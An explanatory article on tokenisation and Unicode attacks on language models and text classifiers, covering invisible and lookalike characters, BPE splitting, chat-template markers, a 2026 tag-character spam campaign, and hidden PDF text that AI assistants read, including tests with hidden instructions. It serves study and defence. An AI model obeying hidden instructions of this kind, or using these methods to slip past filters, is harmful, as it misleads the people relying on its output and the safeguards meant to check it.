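# Tokenisation attacks on language models: how Unicode tricks and token boundaries make models drop or invent content

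## How text becomes tokens, and where content can be lost or added

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on numbers. Before text reaches the model, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its number on that list. These pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words, or runs of bytes. The model also outputs token numbers, which the tokeniser turns back into text.

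A tokenisation attack exploits differences between the text a person sees on screen and the numbers the model receives. An attacker adds an invisible character, swaps a letter for a lookalike from another alphabet, or causes familiar text to be split in unusual places. The model then misses some of the text or reports text that isn't there. The same errors also occur without an attacker. They are hardest to notice in systems that extract names and amounts from thousands of documents, or sort messages into categories, and pass the results to other software without a person checking them.

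One short record will serve to show where things can go wrong. It holds a customer's name, an invoice number and an amount:

> Zoë Lind, 4071982, €950

### From the screen to bytes

A person sees this record as a row of shapes. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard that almost all software follows for text, distinguishes these shapes, called glyphs and supplied by a font, from characters, which exist only as numbers in memory. Each character's number is called its code point. There are 1,114,112 possible code points, and people write them in hexadecimal after the prefix U+. The letter Z is U+005A, ë is U+00EB, the digit 4 is U+0034 and the euro sign is U+20AC. The record has 23 code points, including spaces and commas.

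Code points and visible shapes don't correspond one to one. The ë in Zoë can be a single code point or two, a plain e followed by a combining diaeresis (U+0308), and a good font draws the same letter either way. Letters from different scripts have separate code points even when they look identical, so a Cyrillic а and a Latin a are different characters. Some code points, including Unicode's "format" characters, are invisible. Format characters affect the characters around them and have legitimate uses. The zero-width space (U+200B) marks where a line may break in scripts written without spaces between words, and Persian spelling requires the zero-width non-joiner in some ordinary words.

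Computers store bytes, so each code point needs a byte form, and the usual one is UTF-8. *UTF-8* (Yergeau, 2003), the internet standard for this encoding, gives every character one to four bytes. If the first byte's leading bit is 0, the byte stands alone; otherwise, the number of leading 1s is the number of bytes in the character. Digits and unaccented Latin letters take one byte each. The ë takes two (C3 AB in hexadecimal) and the euro sign three (E2 82 AC), which brings the record to 26 bytes. Every later byte of a character starts with the bits 10, so a program that lands in the middle of a character can always find where it begins and ends. Token boundaries do not always match character boundaries, so some tokens are incomplete, holding only part of a character's bytes.

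### From bytes to tokens

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). As Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain in *Broken Tokens?* (2025), training starts from a large collection of text split into single bytes. The training program finds the most frequent adjacent pair, merges it into a new token and adds that token to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which produces an ordered list of merges. To tokenise a new text, the tokeniser splits it into bytes and applies the merges in that order.

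Berglund and van der Merwe (2023), in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. Their tokeniser has four merges, highest priority first: a + b, a + bc, b + c, and ab + c. On the string abcbcab it goes through these steps:

| Merge applied | Tokens afterwards |
|---|---|
| none yet | a, b, c, b, c, a, b |
| a + b, at its leftmost place | ab, c, b, c, a, b |
| a + b again | ab, c, b, c, ab |
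| b + c | ab, c, bc, ab |
| ab + c | abc, bc, ab |

The tokeniser never applies the merge `a` + `bc`, although it applies two lower-ranked merges. This merge requires a separate `a` next to `bc`, but by the time `bc` exists, the first merge has already joined every `a` into a longer token.

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Berglund and van der Merwe report that it kept each word of "taking a ride on a boat" whole but split "aboard a vessel" into ab, oard, a, ves and sel. Newer vocabularies are larger. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 128,000 entries for DeepSeek-3.2, about 200,000 for Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and 262,144 for Google's Gemma 3. In a vocabulary of this size, a common surname may well be one token and a rare one three or four. Schaeffer and Koyejo point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (2026) that the number of tokens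 in a text depends on the tokeniser, while the number of bytes does not.

Before merging starts, most tokenisers also split the text by fixed rules, and ordinary BPE cannot merge across a split. DeepSeek-3.2, GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 do this by pattern matching, according to *Incremental BPE Tokenization*. Gemma 3 has only a rule about spaces, and the older CodeLlama has no rule. These rules can almost entirely determine how an invoice number is split. Zheng and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Our invoice number 4071982 therefore becomes 407, 198 and 2. In *TokEval*, a suite of tests for tokenisers, Meister (2026) also trained some tokenisers that group digits from the right, as thousands separators do, and those would split the number into 4, 071 and 982. Five others in the same experiments, built with an alternative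 to BPE called UnigramLM, learned no multi-digit tokens.

In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) complain that many developers simply reuse an earlier model's tokeniser. They also point out that small decisions before the merging stage can change the resulting tokens markedly. One such decision is whether to apply normalisation, which rewrites text by fixed Unicode rules so that equivalent characters, such as the two forms of ë, get the same code points.

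Normalisation discards the text's original form. Meister lists it as one of three reasons a tokeniser may fail to reproduce the text it received, along with the handling of spaces and the use of an "unknown" token for anything outside the vocabulary. Using an unknown token can erase a letter of a customer's name before the model processes the text. Byte-level tokenisers, now standard, mostly avoid this because a vocabulary that includes all 256 possible bytes can spell any text.

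After cutting and merging the text, the tokeniser replaces each token with a number. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the message format of the GPT-OSS models gives the numbers for "2 + 2 = 4." as 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. Both 2s are token 17. The plus sign's token (659) includes the space before it, but the space before the second 2 is a separate token (220).

The model uses each number to look up a row in a table. The row contains a vector, a long list of values that training has adjusted, and these vectors are what the model computes with. Nothing in the row for 198 spells out a 1, a 9 and an 8. Whatever a model can do with the spelling of its tokens, it has had to pick up from the contexts in which they occurred. (A token that hardly ever occurred in training can have a nearly useless row, one source of the so-called glitch tokens.)

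### One text, many token sequences

A tokeniser always gives the same result for the same text, because it applies its merges in a fixed order and starts from the left where one merge fits in several places. This result is the standard tokenisation of that text.

Decoding is much more permissive. To turn tokens back into text, the tokeniser just strings their bytes together, and many sequences give the same string. Zheng and colleagues use the word "cat" with a space before it: one token may cover the whole, or the space and "cat" may be separate tokens, or the space, "c" and "at". *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) puts this formally. If V\* stands for all finite sequences of tokens from a vocabulary V, the valid tokenisations of a text x are

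> T(x) = { t in V\* : decode(t) = x }

and exactly one member of that set is standard. The others are alternative tokenisations. Their number grows exponentially with the length of the text. Suppose a vocabulary has a token for every string of one, two or three digits. The seven digits of the invoice number then have 44 possible divisions, of which the tokeniser produces one.

A tokeniser splits a text the same way every time when one program runs it, but another program may split it differently. Berglund and van der Merwe compare two widely used procedures for applying BPE merges. One looks for the highest-priority merge afresh after every step, while the other picks a merge and applies it everywhere before looking again. In a contrived tokeniser that ranks ab + a above a + b, the first procedure splits abababa into aba, b, aba and the second splits it into ab, ab, aba. The two provably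 agree whenever the list of merges is "proper", meaning that any part longer than one symbol in a merge is itself the product of an earlier merge. Lists learned from a corpus in the usual way are proper, but the condition is still worth checking because *Incremental BPE Tokenization* marks Gemma 3's list as improper, so the choice of software could matter for that model. UnigramLM differs more from BPE because it works with probabilities and, as Alqahtani and colleagues note, allows several valid divisions of one text.

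Alternative tokenisations can also arise through carelessness. Berglund and van der Merwe show that joining the tokens of two correctly tokenised pieces can differ from tokenising the joined text. If a program receives the invoice number in two parts, 4071 and 982, tokenises each with Llama 3.1's rule and joins the lists, it gets 407, 1, 982. Tokenising the whole number would have given 407, 198, 2. Both lists decode to 4071982.

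Ideally, a model would compute the same thing from every member of T(x). *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* calls this property tokenisation invariance. Nothing in the model's design enforces it. The two lists select different rows of the embedding table from the second token on, and the model treats them alike only to the extent that it has learned to in training.

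### What one invisible character changes

The table shows the invoice number at each stage, with and without a zero-width space after the fourth digit, again using Llama 3.1's rule for digits.

| Stage | Ordinary number | With U+200B after the fourth digit |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 4071982 | 4071982 |
| Code points | 7 | 8 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 34 30 37 31 39 38 32 | 34 30 37 31 E2 80 8B 39 38 32 |
| Pieces | 407, 198, 2 | 407, 1, the invisible character, 982 |
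| Token numbers | three | four to six |
| Vectors | three rows of the table | the first row the same, the rest different |

Of all the stages, only the screen display stays the same. The token count is a range because the invisible character's three bytes may form one, two or three tokens, depending on the merges in the vocabulary. The tokeniser and model are unchanged, including the vocabulary, the merges, the table of vectors and the model's other learned values. The name and the amount also keep the same tokens, although the amount is now a few places further along.

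The extra character adds a token and also changes where the number is split, so two of its three original tokens, 198 and 2, disappear. A model asked for the invoice number has to treat 407, 1 and 982 as parts of one seven-digit number, and determine whether the extra character between 1 and 982 belongs in the answer. Ordinary software is affected too. A database search for an exact match to 4071982 will not find the altered record.

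The altered record resembles the careless join in the previous section, which gave 407, 1, 982. But its invisible character changes the text, so any program that compares code points can detect it. A defender can detect the careless join only by checking the token numbers, because the text is unchanged.

### Where a message starts and ends

A model receives the separate messages in a chat as one line of text that "is still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a popular software library. Control tokens mark where the user's message stops and the assistant's begins. *LLMON* (2026), a proposal for a markup language for language models, calls them special tokens and defines them as sequences of characters that the tokeniser handles as a unit. Each has its own number, and the tokeniser neither splits it nor merges it with its neighbours.

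In OpenAI's format for GPT-OSS, token 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the heading from the content, and 200007 closes the message. These numbers are just above those of the ordinary vocabulary. If a company asks the model to extract the fields from our record, the sequence starts with 200006, the word "user", 200008, the request and the record as ordinary tokens, and 200007. Another 200006 and the word "assistant" (token 173781) follow, and the model continues from there until it produces a token that means it has finished. The role names are ordinary words that count as roles only because of their position.

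A chat template specifies how to wrap messages in these markers. Every model family has its own template, and even closely related models can differ a lot. Hugging Face's documentation shows two models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, that mark a user's message quite differently. According to the documentation, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Small mistakes also matter. Some tokenisers automatically add a marker for the start of the text, so a program that has already applied a template can easily end up with two.

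Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A language model only ever continues a sequence, and the marker makes a reply the natural continuation. If the message ends with a list of invoices, the model could well add another invoice with a plausible name and amount. A control token also has a spelling, which an ordinary document may contain. Whether that spelling then counts as text or as structure depends on the software around the model.

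### Dropped, invented and hidden content

Dropped content is text in the input that the output omits, alters or does not reflect. If the system returns 4071 as the invoice number for the record with the invisible character, it has dropped 982. A classifier, which returns only a label, can also drop content by returning the label it would give if the amount were not there.

Invented content is output that the system presents as coming from the input but that the input does not contain. Our record, for example, has no due date. If a system fills in "30 June" because invoices usually have a due date, it has invented that date.

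Hidden content is text that is in the data but not visible on the displayed page. Suppose the file with Zoë Lind's invoice also contains the word "paid" in characters that don't show on screen, and the system reports the invoice as paid. The model reported what it received, and the fault lies in the difference between the page and the file, but someone who checks the answer against the page will think the model made it up. Distinguishing invented content from hidden text requires comparing the answer with the file's code points.

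Some cases are hard to classify. A system that returns 4071928 for 4071982 has altered a number that was there and supplied one that was not, so a single wrong field counts under both of the first two headings. A system that receives the number with the invisible character and returns only the seven digits has dropped a character, but most companies would want it to. In Persian text, removing an invisible character could misspell a word. What counts as content depends on the field and the language, and whoever designs the system has to decide it beforehand.

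### Who can cause such failures

A document's author controls all of its text. A supplier who prepares an invoice, for example, chooses every code point in it, including the invisible ones. The sender of a message has the same control, and may be a different person who changes someone else's document before passing it on. A user who picks a display name controls only a few characters, but the name appears in every record that mentions the account and is copied from there into systems the user has never heard of. All three normally supply only text. The tokeniser determines the tokens, and the company's own software adds the markers around each message.

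An alternative tokenisation or a missing marker therefore usually comes from inside the system, for example from a program that joins token lists or one that applies another model's template. But if a service accepts token numbers directly from its customers, an outsider can also choose how the text is divided into tokens.

Unexpected code points often get into text by accident. A person may copy an invoice number from a web page that uses zero-width spaces to control line breaks, or type a name on a device that stores ë as two code points. If a zero-width space (bytes E2 80 8B) appears in the middle of 4071982, the model's error, if it makes one, will be the same whether the space came from a fraudster or a web page.

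## Invisible and lookalike characters that mislead text classifiers

The zero-width space in invoice number 4071982 left all seven digits in place, so a model that ignored the space could still return the right number. Splitting a word does more damage, because the meanings of "fun" and "ding" don't combine to give the meaning of "funding". Text classifiers return only a label, such as "spam" or "complaint", or a score that other software turns into a label, so their output doesn't show whether they missed a word.

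### Two ways to lose a word

Many older classifiers work from a fixed list of whole words. Suppose a spam filter's list contains only "approved", "funding" and "today", with weights of 0.8, 2.1 and 0.1 learned from past mail. The filter counts how often each word occurs, multiplies the counts by the weights and adds up the results, so "funding approved today" scores 3.0. If the sender puts an invisible character between "fun" and "ding", the word no longer matches the list and the score falls to 0.9, although the message looks the same on screen.

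In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) explain that some programs discard a word they can't match, while others replace it with the "unknown" token, usually written UNK. A model learns its vector for UNK from many unrelated rare words, so the vector can hold little of any one word's meaning. Pajola and Conti give the example of a translation system with a small vocabulary, which turns "Liam meets Noel" into "UNK meets UNK". A system that extracts names from documents would lose both names in the same way.

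Classifiers that use word pieces, such as BPE tokens, can instead split an unfamiliar word into familiar parts. For example, "funding" with an invisible character after "fun" becomes "fun", the invisible character and "ding". Each part has a vector, but the model learned the vector for "fun" largely from sentences about games and parties, and the vector for "ding" has little to do with loans. The model's later layers may or may not combine these parts to recover the meaning of "funding".

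| Vocabulary of the classifier | What it receives for "funding" with an invisible character after "fun" |
|---|---|
| Whole words, with an unknown token | UNK |
| Whole words, unmatched words discarded | nothing |
| Single characters, with an unknown token | f, u, n, UNK, d, i, n, g |
| Single characters, unmatched characters discarded | f, u, n, d, i, n, g |
| Word pieces | fun, the invisible character, ding |

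Discarding whatever doesn't match erases the word if the classifier works with whole words, and repairs it if the classifier works with characters.

Lookalike characters also cause both kinds of failure. If a Cyrillic і (U+0456) replaces the Latin i in "funding", a word-based classifier treats the result, "fundіng", as an unknown word. A tokeniser with word pieces may well split it into "fund", "і" and "ng", which preserves the most informative part of the word. The damage depends on which letter changes, so an attacker has reason to try several.

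### Laboratory tests from 2019 to 2022

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, wrote a program called VIPER that replaces each character in a text, with probability p, by one that resembles it. For their attacks on models, they drew the replacements from two lists. The easy list had one accented variant for each upper- and lower-case letter, such as ĉ for c. The harder list had up to 20 variants whose Unicode names refer to the same letter.

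Six students and university employees tried to recover the original sentences, and even when 80% of the characters had been altered, they got at least 93% of the characters right on average. They restored 75% of the sentences perfectly with the easy list. With unaltered sentences the figure was only 72.5%, because people make mistakes when copying.

Eger and colleagues then gave altered text to models for four tasks: turning spelling into pronunciation, labelling parts of speech, grouping words into phrases, and detecting toxic comments. To compare such different tasks, they divided each model's score at a given p by its score on clean text:

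> s\*(p) = s(p) / s(0)

Altering 10% of the characters lowered the pronunciation model's score by 40%. With 40% altered, all three part-of-speech taggers lost more than 40% of their scores, and the largest loss on any task was 82%. The toxic-comment classifiers lost the least, with scores falling by 30% only when 90% of the characters were altered. That figure somewhat understates the damage, because a perfect classifier scores 1 on this task's measure and one that guesses scores 0.5. A 30% loss is therefore more than half of the drop from perfect to guessing.

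An average over many comments also hides how much a single word can matter. When a tenth of the characters were altered, the toxicity score fell for 24.1% of the toxic comments but rose for only 3.2% of the harmless ones. Eger and colleagues compiled a list of 20 offensive words, and in 55% of the successful attacks at least one of them had been altered. Altering one comment that contained an insult cut its score from 3.29 to 0.11, on a scale that adds up the probabilities of six kinds of toxicity. Altering the word "he" in another comment barely changed its score.

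Two years later, Pajola and Conti worked with characters that, unlike accents, are invisible to readers. They identified 24 suitable code points and wrote a program that inserts zero-width characters into the negative words in a sentence, either one in the middle of each word or one between every two adjacent letters. They trained six classifiers to tell positive tweets from negative ones, so that they could compare the effect on different vocabularies. Four were recurrent neural networks, which process a text in order, and two were simpler linear models like the spam filter above. The table shows the share of about 75,000 negative tweets that each classifier labelled positive.

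| Classifier | Unaltered | One invisible character per negative word | One between every two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, characters | 12.1% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| Linear, words | 14.9% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Neural, characters, unmatched ones discarded | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Neural, characters, with UNK | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Neural, words, unmatched ones discarded | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
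| Neural, words, with UNK | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |

For the word-based neural networks, one invisible character did as much harm as many, since one is enough to take a word out of the vocabulary. The character-based network with an unknown token (UNK) got steadily worse as the number of UNKs grew. The attack failed only against the character-based network that discarded unmatched characters. Pajola and Conti conclude that models with unknown tokens are generally more vulnerable. Their figures support this for character-based networks but not for word-based ones, where discarding unknown words was just as bad. Even in the worst case, more than 60% of the tweets kept their negative label, presumably because the other words still conveyed the mood.

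Pajola and Conti also tested 12 commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 1,094 hateful tweets. Eleven were vulnerable, eight of them strongly. But they counted a service as vulnerable if the injection changed its results at all, so the label covers very different degrees of damage. Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity, gave the original tweets a median of 0.95 and the tweets with one invisible character per negative word a median of 0.84. Microsoft's Content Moderator went from 0.99 to 0.97, and to 0.86 with invisible characters between all the letters. A forum that blocks everything above 0.8 would still have caught the typical tweet. IBM's Tone Analyzer, which lists the emotions in a text, did worse. The number of emotions listed both before and after the injection, divided by the number listed in either case, had a median of 0.5. Google Translate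 turned "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you".

Both studies above placed their characters by simple rules, whereas *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) uses a search procedure to place them. The search starts with 32 altered versions of a text, sends each to the model, and keeps the ones that push the output furthest from the original answer or closest to a chosen wrong one. It then recombines those versions and repeats the process for up to ten rounds. The attacker needs to see only the model's output, and the study allowed at most five changes per text.

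They compared invisible characters and lookalikes with two other tricks: control characters that make text appear in a different order from the one in memory, and backspaces that remove a letter from the screen while leaving it in the data. Their eight models included three commercial ones, two for translation and one for toxicity. For the open models that assign labels, the strongest of the four tricks gave these results:

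| Task | Model | Strongest result | Did invisible characters have any effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM's classifier | performance down by up to 75% | no |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | Facebook's RoBERTa | chosen label in up to 80.0% of attempts | yes |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | BERT | chosen label in up to 90.2% of attempts | no |
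| Recognising emotions | DistilBERT | chosen label in up to 79.2% of attempts | no |

The baseline for the 80.0% is about a third, because the attackers aimed at each of the three possible labels in turn, including the right one, and would have "succeeded" that often without changing anything. For names, Boucher and colleagues used a lenient test, counting an attempt as a success if at least one token in the output received the chosen label.

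Invisible characters had no effect on three of these four models. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the training data contained such characters or, more likely for IBM's classifier, that the tokeniser ignores them. The second explanation fits Pajola and Conti's one resistant network, which discarded the characters. Discarding characters doesn't help against lookalikes, which lowered the performance of every model in the study. A tokeniser can skip a zero-width space in most English text without losing anything, but skipping a lookalike would remove a letter from the word.

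Boucher and colleagues also point out that a dishonest company could use these characters to hide bad news in its financial filings from the search engines that stock analysts use. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, tried a similar attack on automatic fact-checkers. They used FEVER, a collection of more than 185,000 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia articles. A fact-checker for this collection finds relevant pages, picks the five most relevant sentences, and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or give too little information. Abdelnabi and Fritz tampered with the evidence but not the claim.

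One of their methods applies Boucher and colleagues' changes to the sentences that would settle the claim. The evidence looks unchanged to a person reading the page, but the fact-checker may fail to retrieve the altered sentence, or may retrieve it and treat it as irrelevant, which shifts the verdict towards "not enough info". They tested this and other attacks on KGAT, a model that weighs several evidence sentences against each other, and on a variant called CorefBERT. They report that the attacks badly degraded fact-checking, but unusual characters account for only part of that, because the attacks also included paraphrases and planted falsehoods. The method works only if the altered sentence replaces the original, which an outsider often can't arrange on a well-guarded website. A supplier who writes an invoice doesn't face this limit, because the altered version is the only one that exists.

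### Why bytes solved only half of the problem

Many of the unknown tokens in these experiments would not occur with a current byte-level tokeniser, which can encode any character, including a zero-width space, as bytes. However, if the three bytes of that space fall between the n and the d of "funding", BPE merges still cannot produce the single token "funding".

A model can lose accuracy even when no word is unknown to it. Eger and colleagues tested models that computed each word's vector from its characters, so that no word could fall outside a vocabulary, and the models still lost much of their accuracy. This happened because the character vectors held almost no information about what characters look like, so the models treated ê as no more similar to e than any other rare symbol. When Eger and colleagues looked up the characters with the most similar vectors to e, i and A, they found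 mostly Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones.

Evidence also suggests that models treat a string differently depending on whether it has its own token. Meister cites an experiment by Lesci and colleagues (2025) in which a model gave a string up to 17 times more probability when it was in the vocabulary than when it was spelled with two tokens. An attacker can remove that advantage from a chosen word by inserting an invisible character. A large model may compensate by using the rest of the sentence, especially if its training data contained many broken words, but only tests of that model can show how often it does.

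Byte-level vocabularies are also not always complete. Meister's test suite for tokenisers includes 16 basic checks, and one of Meister's own tokenisers would have failed the check that the vocabulary covers every byte. Meister had trained this BPE tokeniser only on English text, and noticed the missing bytes only after training a model with it. When a text contains a missing byte, the tokeniser has to produce an unknown token or leave the byte out, as the older systems did. This is one research tokeniser out of several dozen and is not evidence that any commercial model has the same gap. But the check takes very little time, and even a tokeniser researcher overlooked the problem.

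### The "funding" campaign

Senders of phishing mail had found these tricks independently. Pajola and Conti recount that in 2018 the security company Avanan discovered zero-width characters in malicious links that had got past Microsoft Office 365's checks. Microsoft's *Trend-spotting email techniques* (2021) charted a steady rise in email of two other invisible characters, the soft hyphen and the word joiner.

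Microsoft (2026) described a far larger case in September, in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*. Its researchers had written a search rule for email containing tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F), which are invisible copies of the ordinary keyboard characters. They were looking for instructions that a person can't see but an AI assistant can read. The first version kept picking out harmless messages with the flags of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emoji contain tag characters. After the researchers excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches were harmless leftovers from mail gateways and tests by other security researchers.

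On 8 February 2026 the rule matched roughly 21,000 messages, and the next day it matched more than 1.3 million. The researchers opened a sample and found offers of business loans and lines of credit, with no hidden instructions. The sender had put a single tag character, an invisible space (U+E0020), inside words such as "funding".

The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word*, TNW's news report on the campaign, treats this date as contradicting a chart caption in Microsoft's post that puts the peak on 11 February, at over 2.3 million. The chart covers only the week before and the week after the jump, so both dates can be right. Ars Technica's figure of 2.5 million, which TNW also mentions, is higher than anything in the post.

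The mail stopped almost completely every weekend and resumed at full volume on Mondays, as expected of a scheduled bulk mailing. By late March weekday volume had fallen by about 80%, and after 15 May the technique nearly disappeared. On the first day, the messages came from 148 finance-themed domains. The 20 busiest had names built from 28 words, including "capital", "boost" and "guardian". The sender delivered the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, which made it look more like ordinary advertising.

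Microsoft reports that over 99% of the messages triggered defences that didn't depend on detecting tag characters. These included sender and link reputation, sender identity checks, and machine-learning classifiers for spam and phishing. At that rate, fewer than 24,000 messages would have avoided these defences on the busiest day. Some of those may still have triggered the rule for tag characters, which are suspicious because they are so rare in normal mail.

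### Keyword filters and language models

A keyword filter misses the altered "funding" for the same reason that an exact search misses the altered invoice number, unless an earlier step has removed the invisible character. The campaign shows that somebody thought the trick worth using on more than a million messages a day, but it provides little evidence of how many filters still lack that step. Microsoft only advises companies to test their own filters.

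TNW concludes that the evasion failed, and it did fail against Microsoft's defences as a whole. But the combined figure of 99% can't show whether the invisible characters weakened any single layer, because a message from a sender with a bad reputation will set off an alarm whatever its words are. The machine-learning classifiers may have done worse on "fun" and "ding" than they would have done on "funding". Measuring that would require running the same messages through one classifier with and without the characters, as Pajola and Conti did with their tweets.

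ActiveCampaign made a comparison of this sort and told Microsoft that its own moderation system gives messages with invisible characters the same verdicts as clean copies. If that was also true in February, the invisible characters weren't what got the mail through ActiveCampaign's checks. The campaign's history also suggests this, since the security company Fortra described it in September 2025, before the tag characters appeared, and it continued after they disappeared.

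Microsoft suggests that the attackers in this campaign were really targeting machine-learning classifiers. It says a tokeniser might split "funding" into "fun", an unexpected character and "ding", or might produce rare or unknown tokens. This is plausible, because the tag space is F3 A0 80 A0 in UTF-8, and ordinary text contains so few characters beginning with F3 that a vocabulary may have no merges for them. "Funding" could then take up to six tokens, one for each half of the word and four for the character in between. A tokeniser that learned its bytes from a sample of English might not have F3 at all. But Microsoft didn't test how any model handles the result, and the studies from 2019 to 2022 used models much smaller than those now in use.

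Researchers have misled filters that guard AI systems in similar ways.

The 99% figure offers little reassurance to a company that uses a language model to sort its own records. Microsoft's filter could also check senders, links and network addresses. A program that labels complaints, contracts or invoices often has only the text, so if the one word that decides the label is broken up, no other check can catch the mistake.

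## Hidden text that the model reads and people do not see

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that was not visible on the page. Both assistants answered all six correctly. The hidden question asked for the solutions of t² − 11t + 24 = 0, which are 3 and 8.

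### Two versions of a quiz

Howard prepared two PDF files and checked that their pages looked the same. Quiz A, the control, contained the five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. Quiz B had the same printed content plus text that software could extract but a reader couldn't see. This hidden text contained the sixth problem, a request for any AI solver to identify its provider and version, a request for a cryptographic signature, and an instruction based on *The Shining*. Howard also swapped two of the visible questions in the file's data, but not on the page.

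Each assistant received each file in a fresh session, with a prompt for a complete worked answer sheet. The prompt didn't mention hidden text. Neither assistant added a problem to Quiz A, but both solved the hidden sixth problem in Quiz B. Claude wrote on its answer sheet that it had found this problem only in the file's extractable text and had solved it to be complete. Codex also noted that Problem 6 wasn't part of the visible quiz, then wrote, "Embedded AI-directed notes are treated as document content, not instructions."

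Neither assistant repeated the line from *The Shining*, supplied a signature or named its model. But both treated the extra algebra problem in the algebra quiz as part of the work. A rule against obeying embedded instructions doesn't cover such a problem, because it isn't addressed to an AI.

The sixth answer came from an equation hidden in the file, so the assistants invented nothing, although a teacher comparing the answer sheet with the printed quiz would probably think the assistant had made up a question. In the control, the same request without the hidden text produced no sixth problem. Howard ran each combination only once, so we can't tell from the four answer sheets how often this happens.

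### How a PDF's text can differ from its page

The text inside a PDF can differ from what the page displays. In this case, the extra problem was already in the text the tokeniser received, written in ordinary letters and digits, so the tokeniser did not cause the error.

A PDF stores codes for the shapes to draw on the page. Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that a viewer uses the font to draw each code's shape, while a text extractor usually looks up the code's Unicode character in a separate table. A file can also supply replacement text for a passage, which is useful for screen readers. The PDF standard doesn't require the displayed and extracted text to match, so a page can show "SAFE" while some extractors return "FRAUD".

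*PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden instructions, lists simpler ways to hide text: letters in the background colour, tiny letters and text outside the visible page area. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,250 reais for a white-on-white sentence instructing AI how to assess their case, according to Lrytas' *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026), a Lithuanian news report.

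Extraction can also change a document's meaning even when all its text is visible. A file may store the whole left column of a table before the right one, and an extractor that follows this order separates the items in each row. On an invoice, this could attach an amount to the wrong product even if no one has tampered with the file.

Liu and Ming identified 25 gaps, or ways that the text extracted from a PDF can differ from the page people see, and tested them on seven commercial AI services using the models available in March 2026. They counted a service as exposed to a gap if its answer followed the extracted text instead of the page in at least one of ten attempts. Each service was exposed to between 12 and 21 of the 25 gaps. Exposure depended mainly on the software that prepared the PDF for the model, so two companies using the same model can get different text from the same invoice.

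Some services convert pages to images first, which avoids many of these problems because the model works from what a person sees. But Liu and Ming found one web product where hidden text had no effect in short PDFs but did in longer ones, possibly because the product switched to text extraction.

### An invisible copy of the keyboard

Text can also be hidden without a PDF. The spam campaign put a single tag character inside "funding", but a run of tag characters can spell a whole sentence that doesn't show on screen.

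Whistler and Adams (1999), in *Language Tagging in Unicode Plain Text*, proposed these characters to label the language of a passage, for example so that a spell-checker could choose the right dictionary. Markup languages such as HTML use ordinary characters for both labels and content, which makes the two harder to separate, so Whistler and Adams wanted characters that served only as labels. Their set consists of the 95 invisible copies of keyboard characters and two more characters that start and cancel a label. In their security section, they reported no known issues.

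The labels never caught on. The RFC Editor's *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters* retired the proposal in 2010, calling them "an idea whose time never quite came". The characters remain in Unicode, and the Unicode Consortium's *Language Tagging and Tag Characters* gives flag emoji as their current use.

Two sensible rules make Unicode tag characters good at carrying hidden messages. Embrace The Red's security blog post *ASCII Smuggler Tool* quotes Unicode's rule that software that does not support tag characters shows nothing in their place. Whistler and Adams also specified that such software should leave the characters unchanged, so a hidden message can pass through several programs intact.

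*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) describes a tool that hides a request in a homework assignment so that teachers can spot answers copied from a chatbot. In tests, the hidden text survived Word, Google Docs, Gmail, Outlook and export from PDF, but not posting on X.

Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* includes a harmless example file that appears to contain only a pair of square brackets. A list of the file's code points shows 12 tag characters between the brackets, spelling "Language Log".

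An invisible L and an ordinary L have different code points and different tokens, so a model has no direct way to link them. But the UTF-8 forms of all tag characters start with the same two bytes, and the last byte goes up by one from each letter to the next within upper case and within lower case. If the tokeniser has no single token for each tag character, it may split the character into a few tokens that each cover only some of its bytes, with the first token always the same and the last different for each letter. A model could learn to ignore the repeated part and decode the rest like a simple substitution cipher.

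*Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) found this pattern in another rare part of Unicode. In its example, an OpenAI tokeniser turns 29 of 30 consecutive musical symbols into three tokens each. The first two tokens are always the same, and the third token's ID rises by one with each symbol. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could decode messages written in these symbols almost perfectly. But a model doesn't compute with token IDs, so their order can't explain how Claude learned to decode the symbols. Embrace The Red suggests that the training data contained tag characters, though this is a guess.

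### How often models follow invisible instructions

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested models on 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a wrong answer. Graves hid the instructions either in tag characters or in long sequences built from two zero-width characters. Some runs gave the model no hint, others listed the code points that hid a message, and others gave full rules for decoding them. In half of the test conditions, the model could also write and run Python.

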